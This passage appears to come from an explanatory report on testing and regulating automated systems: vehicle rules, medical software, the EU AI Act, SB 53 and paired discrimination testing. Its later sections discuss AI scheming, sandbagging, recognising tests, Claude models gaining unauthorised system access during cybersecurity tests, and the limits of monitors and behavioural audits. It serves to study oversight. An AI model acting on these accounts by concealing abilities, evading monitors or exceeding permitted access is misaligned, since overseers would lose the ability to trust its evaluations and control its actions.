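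The other version, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as Global Technical Regulation No. 26, has no direct effect on carmakers. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, says in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that each country is expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of the text, and to explain in writing if it can't. The law firm Sidley Austin predicts in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* that the United States almost certainly won't copy it into its own regulations. UNECE reports that China's representative described a national regulation based on the draft but with more detailed provisions.

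#### What the manufacturer has to show

The manufacturer first describes the operational design domain, then tests the system in simulation, on a track and on public roads. Track tests can check whether the real vehicle brakes as the simulator predicts, and road tests can expose it to situations that nobody thought to simulate. The manufacturer also has to show that the simulator is credible. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complains that this requirement extends to the qualifications of individual simulation staff.

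These results go into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is free from unreasonable risk. The manufacturer must also operate a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding hazards, approving changes and responding to incidents. Internal and external auditors check these procedures periodically. Each vehicle carries a recorder for safety-related data, which investigators can read through an electronic interface.

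Under the 1958 agreement, a government approval authority reviews all this before sale and may ask for demonstrations or further tests. The European Commission proposed guidance in April 2026 on how the authority's assessors should choose these confirmatory tests. According to UNECE, the choice depends on the feature, its operational design domain and the scenarios in the safety case. The tests may be virtual and may take place inside the domain, at its edge or outside it. For a motorway system limited to dry weather, an assessor might test a car cutting in with an unusually small gap and then add snow.

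An authority can't run enough confirmatory tests to prove a manufacturer's claim. If a system passes 20 random situations without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is still about 14% under the zero-failure rule. Most of the statistical evidence therefore has to come from the manufacturer, and the authority's main job is to judge whether that evidence is trustworthy.

Approval of the vehicle type doesn't always let the car drive itself. The UK government plans a separate authorisation to check whether the vehicle can travel safely and legally without a driver on British roads. Ministers will then have to assess the performance of the self-driving fleet every year.

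#### Why the drafters relied less on fixed tests

The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and reporting from the road than on strict test methods and pass-or-fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The EU had moved in the same direction in its 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, manufacturers' safety documents have to supplement tests because these systems are complex.

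The rules also had to suit very different vehicles. Regulation No. 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, and it doesn't prescribe a technology. A cut-in test at 110 km/h would be useless for a slow town shuttle. The text also had to work in different legal systems, since European authorities approve vehicles before sale while American manufacturers certify their own.

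The Volkswagen case is another argument for this approach. A manufacturer that knew all the scenarios in a driving test could tune its software to them, even without intending to cheat.

#### Supporters and critics

In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, who leads research on safe autonomy at Warwick, welcomed the safety case and continued learning from deployment as a departure from traditional vehicle regulation. Richard Damm, who chairs the UN working party behind the rules, told AFP that they were "not a compromise on safety". The FIA, the international motoring federation, was more guarded in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), calling the rules a beginning and saying the true test would come from experience on the road.

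The sharpest criticism came earlier, from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, when NHTSA asked for comments on the draft of the global version. The Alliance supported adoption but objected that the draft required "sufficient" validation without defining it, so a manufacturer could never be certain it had tested enough. It asked for measurable criteria based on scenarios. It also objected to an outright requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions", because a sensor may be obscured or another driver may act unpredictably.

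Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, also wanted objective criteria, but was mainly concerned with who would check the safety case. In the United States, NHTSA usually investigates only after vehicles are on the road. Consumer Reports warned that without independent assessment, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". The Alliance doubted that outside testers would have the technical capacity to judge performance across complex scenarios, and argued that outside review doesn't make judgements about a company's internal processes any less subjective.

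Consumer Reports has the better argument on this point. An outside reviewer may misjudge a safety case, but a manufacturer that reviews its own has a financial reason to approve it. The Alliance is right that a regulation without numbers can leave both sides unsure what counts as enough. Regulators could address much of that objection by publishing minimum results for common situations, such as cut-ins and pedestrians crossing, while keeping the exact test cases private. The draft guidance on the competent and careful driver does less because, according to GlobalAutoRegs, it does not favor any approach.

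#### Reports from the road

After release, manufacturers must notify authorities quickly of critical events, send short-term reports on significant ones, and report periodically on wider trends. The Alliance objects that the draft counts any injury needing "medical attention", which could include one treated with a bandage from a pharmacy. It also objects to counting every car that needs towing, because minor sensor damage can immobilise an automated vehicle.

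A low threshold gives regulators earlier warning of a change, but it causes problems when comparing automated cars with human drivers, whose minor injuries often go unreported.

Consumer Reports asked for the number of miles driven with the system engaged, to serve as a denominator. It also wanted reports to state whether the car had left its operational design domain and whether a remote operator had helped. If only an injury or a tow triggered a report, even reports with these details could miss failures such as Waymo's at the freeway closure. In October 2026, NHTSA sent the UN drafting group an outline whose potential chapters include work zones and interactions with emergency responders.

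### Medical software in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. The FDA judges this intended use from evidence such as the product's label and advertising. The maker runs the tests and submits the results. FDA reviewers can ask for more data and inspect the company, but they don't normally receive the model's weights.

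Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route, which doesn't require this comparison. The highest-risk devices need premarket approval, which usually requires clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness. The 510(k) route is quick, but small losses can add up as each new device is compared with an earlier one.

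Regulators can authorise an AI system for a narrowly defined use. In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which detects diabetic retinopathy, through the De Novo route. The authorisation covered adults with diabetes who had no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and it specified one model of camera. It followed a study of 900 patients with diabetes at ten primary care sites, in which the system correctly identified 87.4% of patients with more than mild disease and 89.5% of those without it.

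#### Clearing changes in advance

A device maker normally needs a new FDA review for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since a December 2022 change in the law, it can instead ask the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The plan lists the intended changes, the tests each must pass, and the likely benefits and risks.

For example, the maker of a retinal system might plan to retrain it on photographs from a second camera. The plan could require the new version to detect at least 85% of cases on a fresh set of photographs from that camera and to perform no worse on photographs from the first. If the new version passed, the maker could release it without another application. If it failed, or if the maker also wanted it to detect glaucoma, the maker could not release it under the plan. This legally binding form of pre-specification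 suits software that changes often. It works best for narrow devices, because nobody can list in advance every way that a new underlying model might change a general chatbot's answers.

#### Chatbots outside review

Consumer chatbots can fall outside this system because of what their makers say they are for. OpenAI describes ChatGPT Health as not intended for diagnosis or treatment. US law also doesn't count software as a device if it only encourages a healthy lifestyle, such as an app that suggests exercise. A separate exclusion covers some software that supports doctors' decisions, if the doctor can independently review the reasons for its recommendations. This exclusion doesn't apply to advice given directly to patients.

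A disclaimer alone doesn't exempt a product from FDA review, since the agency can consider other evidence of what the maker intends. But because review depends on intended use, a tool that reads photographs from one camera needs a clinical study, while a chatbot that tells someone with asthma whether to go to hospital may need no application. Limiting review to stated uses makes testing manageable but rewards developers for describing those uses vaguely.

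A generative AI chatbot that offers general encouragement may count as a wellness product, while one sold as a treatment for depression is a medical device. The FDA had not authorised any generative AI device for mental health when one of its advisory committees discussed such tools in November 2025. The committee considered a hypothetical chatbot that a doctor would prescribe to adults with major depression, and then how the risks would change if people could use it without a prescription. Some states have acted separately. Illinois passed a law in August 2025 that bars AI systems from providing therapy, although licensed professionals may still use them for administrative work.

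The European Union also classifies medical software by its intended purpose. Under its medical device regulation, most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs an assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a national government has designated to check products before sale. A general chatbot whose maker claims no medical purpose can avoid this review too.

### Testing duties in the EU AI Act

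The EU AI Act (2024) regulates some AI systems by use and some models by their capabilities. High-risk uses under the Act include hiring, credit scoring and emergency patient triage. The Act also covers many medical devices that need a notified body's assessment.

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to test them before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose, and to state each system's accuracy in its instructions. The Act sets no numerical thresholds, so a provider of a triage system would have to choose and justify its own limit for missed emergencies. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the provider carries out the conformity assessment without an outside body. Medical devices and other regulated products go through their existing approval process.

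National authorities can obtain the provider's documents and data. They can demand source code only if they need it to assess compliance and have exhausted other methods, including testing, or found them insufficient. Bodies that protect fundamental rights can ask for a test of the system when the documents don't show whether the law has been broken. The legislators thus treated outside testing as less intrusive than inspecting the code.

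The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these high-risk duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It argued that the technical standards that companies needed were not ready.

#### General-purpose models with systemic risk

The EU AI Act's separate duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations could pose a systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm across the EU. The developer of such a model must evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously. The developer must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

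The Commission can enforce these duties from August 2026. It can request documents, appoint independent experts and evaluate a model itself, either through the developer's normal interface or with deeper access. Developers don't need the Commission's approval to release a model, but the Commission can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, while Meta refused. Under its safety chapter, signatories commit to run rigorous evaluations, try to draw out a model's full abilities, and guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. The chapter also requires independent outside evaluators in many cases, but not when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe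 or when the developer can't find qualified evaluators. The code sets no common pass mark. Each developer must define and justify the levels of risk it will accept, so two companies could respond differently to the same result.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators.

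The law doesn't require outside evaluators or specify which tests to run. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also send the office regular summaries of risks from models they use internally. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the published framework.

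SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk of a health assistant giving dangerous asthma advice to thousands of people in separate conversations would probably not qualify. The law may help outsiders learn what a developer tested for, but a developer can comply while running weak tests, as long as it describes them accurately and follows its own framework.

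### Paired testing as enforcement

Housing law in the United States offers a way to test a company without its cooperation. A fair-housing group recruits two people, for example one Black and one white, and assigns them similar incomes, family circumstances and housing needs. Both contact the same agent about the same advertised flat, then separately record what the agent tells and shows them. A single difference in treatment may be an accident, so investigators look for a pattern across many pairs.

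In 2012, the US housing department ran more than 8,000 such tests in 28 metropolitan areas. Agents mentioned 11.4% fewer available homes to Black renters than to equally qualified white renters, and showed them 4.2% fewer. The results can also lead to lawsuits. In 1982, the Supreme Court ruled in *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* that a Black tester could sue after an agent falsely told her that no apartments were available, even though she had never intended to rent one.

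The method carries over easily to a chatbot that answers enquiries for a landlord. Suppose a tester sends it 1,000 pairs of messages that differ only in the applicant's name:

| Chatbot's response | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Offers both applicants a viewing | 700 |
| Offers neither a viewing | 210 |
| Offers only the white-sounding name a viewing | 60 |
| Offers only the Black-sounding name a viewing | 30 |

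Pairs with the same outcome don't affect the difference. Of the other 90, 60 favour the white-sounding name and 30 favour the other name, a gap of 3 percentage points across all pairs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 5 points. As in a metamorphic test, the tester should also send pairs of identical messages to measure chance variation. Differences within these pairs should favour each side about equally often.

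Testing the live product also means that messages can arrive like any customer's, so nothing obvious would lead the operator or the model to respond differently. A thousand near-identical messages from one account would reveal the test, so testers need to spread them out and vary the wording between pairs. Testers may also break a website's terms of use by creating false profiles. In 2020, a federal court in Washington ruled in *Sandvig v. Barr* that researchers who did this to study discrimination would not violate the main US computer-crime law, although a company might still close their accounts.

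Paired tests detect different treatment of matched applicants but can miss other forms of discrimination. If a chatbot rejected everyone from certain postcodes, both members of each pair would get the same answer, even if most of the people it rejected were Black.

#### The Heckman critique

The economist James Heckman argued in the 1990s that paired tests can mislead because no two testers match completely. A landlord may notice differences in manner or confidence that the researchers didn't record. If one group's testers are more confident on average, the result will mix the effect of confidence with the effect of race.

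Heckman's less obvious point is that the test can mislead even when the averages are equal. Suppose an employer interviews anyone whose overall quality passes a cutoff. The unrecorded part of quality averages zero in both groups and follows a bell curve, but its standard deviation is 1 point in group A and 2 points in group B. The employer applies the same cutoff to everyone:

| Recorded quality of the matched applicants | Group A passes | Group B passes |
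|---|---|---|
| One point below the cutoff | 16% | 31% |
| One point above the cutoff | 84% | 69% |

The employer seems to favour group B when applications are weak and group A when they are strong. A researcher who tested only one level of quality would report discrimination against one group, even though the employer applied the same rule to every application. The economist David Neumark later proposed varying the quality of the applications so that researchers can estimate the difference in spread and correct for it.

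Much of this problem disappears with a text-only AI product. The system receives only the message and accompanying account data, so if testers control both, their manner and confidence can't affect the result. The system may still infer what the message leaves out. A name can suggest an applicant's age or income as well as race, and a model may have learned to treat missing information as riskier for one group than another. Testers can use many names for each group, state facts such as income explicitly, and include both weak and strong applicants. If the product gives a score as well as a decision, they should also compare average scores, which don't depend on where the cutoff falls.

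These refinements help explain why the system treats two applicants differently, but they may not excuse it. A landlord who rejects someone because of assumptions based on that person's race is generally breaking US housing law, even if the assumptions are accurate on average. If a test shows that a landlord's chatbot gives different answers to messages that differ only in a name signalling race, the landlord has to account for the difference.

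## Judging a finished evaluation

Most people who rely on an evaluation did not run it. A regulator, a hospital or a judge receives a report, often from the company whose product it describes, and has to decide whether its conclusion follows. They can rarely repeat the tests, but they can trace the reasoning back from the conclusion and look for a flaw that would overturn it.

### Tracing a conclusion back to its assumptions

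Suppose a developer wants to release a health assistant because it met the 5% limit for missed emergencies. With invented figures, a reviewer could set out the reasoning like this:

| Step | What the developer reports | What could overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | The assistant is safe enough for the public | The tests covered only adults |
| Argument | The upper bound on the failure rate is below 5% | The calculation counted repeats as separate cases |
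| Result | 12 misses in 500 cases, so an upper bound of about 4.2% | The grader overlooked some misses |
| Test | 500 written cases, 60 of them about asthma | Asthma is more common among real emergencies |
| Assumption | The assistant treats real users as it treated the test cases | It recognised the test |

The reviewer then works out how wrong each step would have to be to reverse the conclusion. If the grader caught fewer than about five-sixths of the misses, the upper bound would exceed 5%. If the 500 answers came from 50 cases run ten times each, with an intraclass correlation of 0.5, they would be only as informative as 91 separate cases, and the bound would be about 8%. If all 12 misses involved asthma, the assistant failed in 20% of asthma cases, so its overall failure rate would reach 5% if asthma made up a quarter of real emergencies.

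Some of these steps are easy to check. The test log records how often each case ran, and a physician can re-mark a sample of answers. It is much harder to tell whether the assistant recognised the test, so doubt about that may remain after the other doubts are resolved.

The reviewer also needs to ask how likely the same result would have been if the claim were false. Suppose a reviewer is 80% confident that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and the model then fails a set of tests for it. A model without the ability would fail them 95% of the time. If a model with the ability would fail only 10% of the time, the reviewer's confidence should rise to 97%. If such a model would fail 90% of the time because it hides what it can do, the same result should raise confidence only to 81%.

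METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks from its own models. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) used a checklist to confirm the assumptions behind the conclusion. For *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR's reviewers asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. Reviewers should also list the ways a system could cause harm, and the steps they think are weakest, before they read the developer's list. Otherwise they tend to check the risks the developer thought of and miss the rest.

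An unfavourable answer to any of these questions can change the verdict:

- Does the claim cover the product, users and uses that the decision is about?
- Would the result have been much less likely if the claim were false?
- How many separate situations produced the result?
- How many failures could the graders have missed?
- Could the system have recognised the test and behaved differently?
- Did the developer withhold anything that could alter the conclusion?
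- What change to the product or its use would make the conclusion out of date?

### DeepMind's argument that Gemini could not scheme

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for using its model Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. The case concerned scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. DeepMind did not try to prove that the model's goals were good. It argued that the model was not capable enough to cause severe harm by scheming, in two steps:

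1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, meaning an understanding of what it is and how people are using and overseeing it.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these, according to DeepMind's tests of both.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports a review of this argument by six reviewers, who each spent about a day a week on it for three months.

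The second step holds if either inability claim is true, so a single wrong claim doesn't defeat it. Suppose each set of tests has a 20% chance of missing an ability that the model has. If the errors are independent, both sets will be wrong only 4% of the time. But if the model deliberately underperforms (sandbagging), both could be wrong for the same reason, as often as 20% of the time. The first step has no similar protection, so if a model can cause severe harm without exceptional stealth, the whole argument fails, however well the tests were done.

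#### The counter-cases

Barrett and colleagues therefore looked for severe harm that had required no stealth. In two cases, one bad change got past ordinary controls. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

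CrowdStrike is a better example than Knight Capital. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers chose their own thresholds, including losses above $1 billion, and Knight Capital lost less than half of that. Both events were accidents, and DeepMind could object that a saboteur, unlike a careless engineer, has to hide an intention. But a saboteur could make a change that looks like a mistake, and DeepMind had offered little evidence that ordinary oversight would stop it. The reviewers found only a short comparison with human employees to support that premise, and no formal threat model or worked examples.

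Barrett and colleagues developed three longer arguments against the safety case, which they call counter-cases:

- **The tests can't carry the claim.** DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, and its stealth tests were less independent than their number suggested. It also hadn't made clear whether the claim covered only the model or also the tools and memory that staff might give it.
- **Human oversight may not work on AI as it does on employees.** A model can act faster than a person and produce more than anyone can read, and many copies can make the same error at once. People who supervise it may also grow tired of alerts or trust it too much.
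- **Testing the product is not enough.** Industries such as aviation and nuclear power also examine the organisation and the process that made the product.

The reviewers' main complaint about situational awareness was that DeepMind's tests covered too little of it. The tests measured whether the model would use knowledge of its situation to lift particular constraints on itself. A model could fail those tasks and still understand enough to cause harm in another way. The sources DeepMind cited supported the claim that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety, but they did not establish that "basic" awareness was the right minimum for severe harm.

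#### What the evidence did support

For each claim, the reviewers compared how well the results would fit if the claim were true and if it were false. They gave their judgements in words because the probabilities they needed would have been too subjective.

| Tests | Moderate support | Weak support |
|---|---|---|
| Stealth | The model does not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks | It lacks such stealth in real use |
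| Situational awareness | Current models do not reliably show the particular behaviours that the tests measured | They lack basic situational awareness in real use |

The reviewers concluded that the safety case had important gaps for such a high-stakes decision, and that behavioural tests of a black-box model could not provide enough assurance on their own. This conclusion is fair if DeepMind used the safety case to make a release decision, but the reviewers could not tell whether it had done so or had written the safety case as research. If it was research, the missing documents about hazards and oversight are a less serious failing, though the problem with the first step remains.

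DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft. The main text of the review reports no reply to the criticisms.

The conclusion would also have needed an expiry date. Developers try to make models better at understanding their own situation because this makes them more useful, so ordinary product development could give models an ability that the safety case relied on them lacking.

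### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic also relied partly on limited capabilities, but its argument had more parts. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) made eight main claims about misalignment, including that Anthropic's models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment.

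Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

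A reviewer can accept a conclusion while rejecting much of the argument for it. This matters because some reasons stay valid longer than others. After a model gains new tools, good evidence that it has no harmful goals might still be of some use, but evidence that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe might not be.

Showing that a model lacks a capability is also getting harder. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, including some involving research and development. The tasks were not hard enough to set an upper limit on what the model could do. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but METR based this conclusion on past trends and information from Anthropic as well as its own tests.

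In March, METR (2026) had reached a similar split verdict on Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was very low but thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the alignment assessment, which had also missed some minor misbehaviour. METR was more confident because people had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence a company can't offer for a model it hasn't released.

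### What access to private material changed

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, without the broader access that METR later received. The internal report included examples missing from the public version, and these led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader could have followed all the reasoning in the public report and still been too confident in the safeguards.

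The private material also made a claim about research speed look less certain. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public report in August described a large speed-up from AI that had not yet reached a factor of two, but the central estimate in the private report was only slightly below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. After seeing the private report and other internal data, METR's reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

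Preparing for a review can also turn up evidence that the developer has missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. It reported three in July. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, it found a set missed by the search, containing a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious.

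#### Terms for embedded assessors

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish some safety information because it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Outside evaluators can examine this material and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in mid-November.

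| | METR's October review | METR staff at Anthropic | Embedded assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Three authors from METR | Six METR employees | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | The internal risk report | Employee-like, including internal tools | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Power to block publication | Yes, but Anthropic did not use it | No | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |
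| Power to redact | Yes, but Anthropic removed nothing | Yes, for narrow categories | Yes, for confidential information |

Anthropic's arrangement seems better suited to finding unexpected problems, because an assessor with an employee's access can follow a lead from one team to another. An agreed scope may prevent this. But OpenAI's four organisations can bring different methods, and one may notice what another misses. Requests for delay matter most when a release is close, since a report that appears afterwards can't influence the decision.

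The right to redact can leave readers with little to check, even when a company can't stop publication. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on the missing evidence. By contrast, METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with four companies, that redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted it.

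When the evidence is private, readers have to rely more on the reviewer's independence. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies provide access and free use of their models. A company that can withdraw this access still has some influence over the reviewer.

### The dispute over looking inside the model

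Private documents and more transcripts still mostly describe what a model has done. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that no amount of such evidence can support some of the claims that laws and safety reports now make. They consider behavioural tests sufficient to measure bias, set limits on robustness, or show that a model has an ability, but insufficient to verify that a model has no hidden objectives or does not deceive. A model that hides an objective during testing can leave the same record as one that never had it, a problem that Srivastava quantified.

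Seth and Sankarapu use the term "audit gap" for the difference between the access that verification would require and the access that outsiders can get. Of the 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks they reviewed, they looked most closely at seven and found none for which outsiders could get enough access to verify every claim.

Black-box tests cannot prove that a model has no hidden objective, but their results may still make one more or less likely. If a hidden objective would often affect the model's behaviour in realistic situations, finding no sign of it across many varied tests is some evidence against it. The same result is much weaker evidence against an objective that the model would act on only once, when certain that nobody was watching.

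Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) think that behavioural tests can do much more than they do now. *Position* compares two negotiators who win the same discount for a client, one by persuasion and the other by threats. A score based on the discount would rate the negotiators equally, but a record of their actions would show the difference. The paper also cites robot controllers that earned normal scores in simulation while using only full power or none, which could damage a real machine. The researchers want evaluators to study sequences of actions and systematically change an agent's surroundings to learn what drives its behaviour.

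Tests like these could reveal some hidden objectives. AISI's sabotage scenarios, for example, varied whether a model was working on its own replacement. If a model did worse work only when it was, the difference would suggest a motive that could not be seen in its average score. But Cherep and colleagues also accept that failing to detect a capacity does not prove it is absent, and they present behavioural tests as a complement to the study of a model's internals. They disagree with Seth and Sankarapu mainly about where researchers should put their effort.

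#### What internal evidence adds

Seth and Sankarapu describe a blind exercise that provides some of the best evidence for looking inside a model. Researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. Teams with interpretability tools, which help explain a model's internal workings, did considerably better than the unsuccessful team, which had neither the tools nor access to the data. This shows the value of deeper access, but not how much of the advantage came from the tools rather than the data.

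Linear probes give a more direct measure. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, using examples labelled honest or deceptive. They then use it to detect the same pattern while the model produces new answers. In one set of tests that Seth and Sankarapu cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Other researchers used probes to study reasoning models and found that an internal signal associated with refusing a request could drop sharply before the model began its final answer, which someone who saw only that answer would have missed.

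A 1% false-alarm rate is still high when deception is rare. Suppose a model gives a million answers and 100 of them are deceptive. The probe would catch at least 95 of these but also flag about 10,000 honest answers, so only about 1% of its alarms would be right. It would narrow the search from a million answers to about 10,000, and people or other tests would then have to find the deceptive ones among them.

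Sparse autoencoders, which try to separate a model's activations into recognisable concepts, have performed worse than simple probes on some practical tasks, and in one comparison did no better than random baselines. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that using such methods for safety can create false confidence if the understanding they provide is partial or incorrect. Seth and Sankarapu also accept that interpretability is not yet mature enough to close the gap on its own.

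Outsiders usually can't use even the methods that work, because probes require access to activations and labelled examples. Seth and Sankarapu propose that existing voluntary pre-release testing also include probes, comparisons of a model before and after training, and activation patching, in which researchers replace some of a model's internal values to see whether its output changes. OpenAI may have taken a step in this direction by choosing Goodfire, an interpretability company, as an embedded assessor.

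A probe that raises no alarm can be valuable evidence, but only if it would have detected this model's way of hiding things. Take the reviewer who was 81% confident, after behavioural tests, that a model lacked a dangerous ability. Suppose a probe clears 99% of models with nothing to hide and misses only 5% of those concealing the ability. If it clears this model, the reviewer's confidence should rise to about 99%. If the probe instead misses half of the concealing models because its training examples didn't resemble them, confidence should rise only to about 89%.
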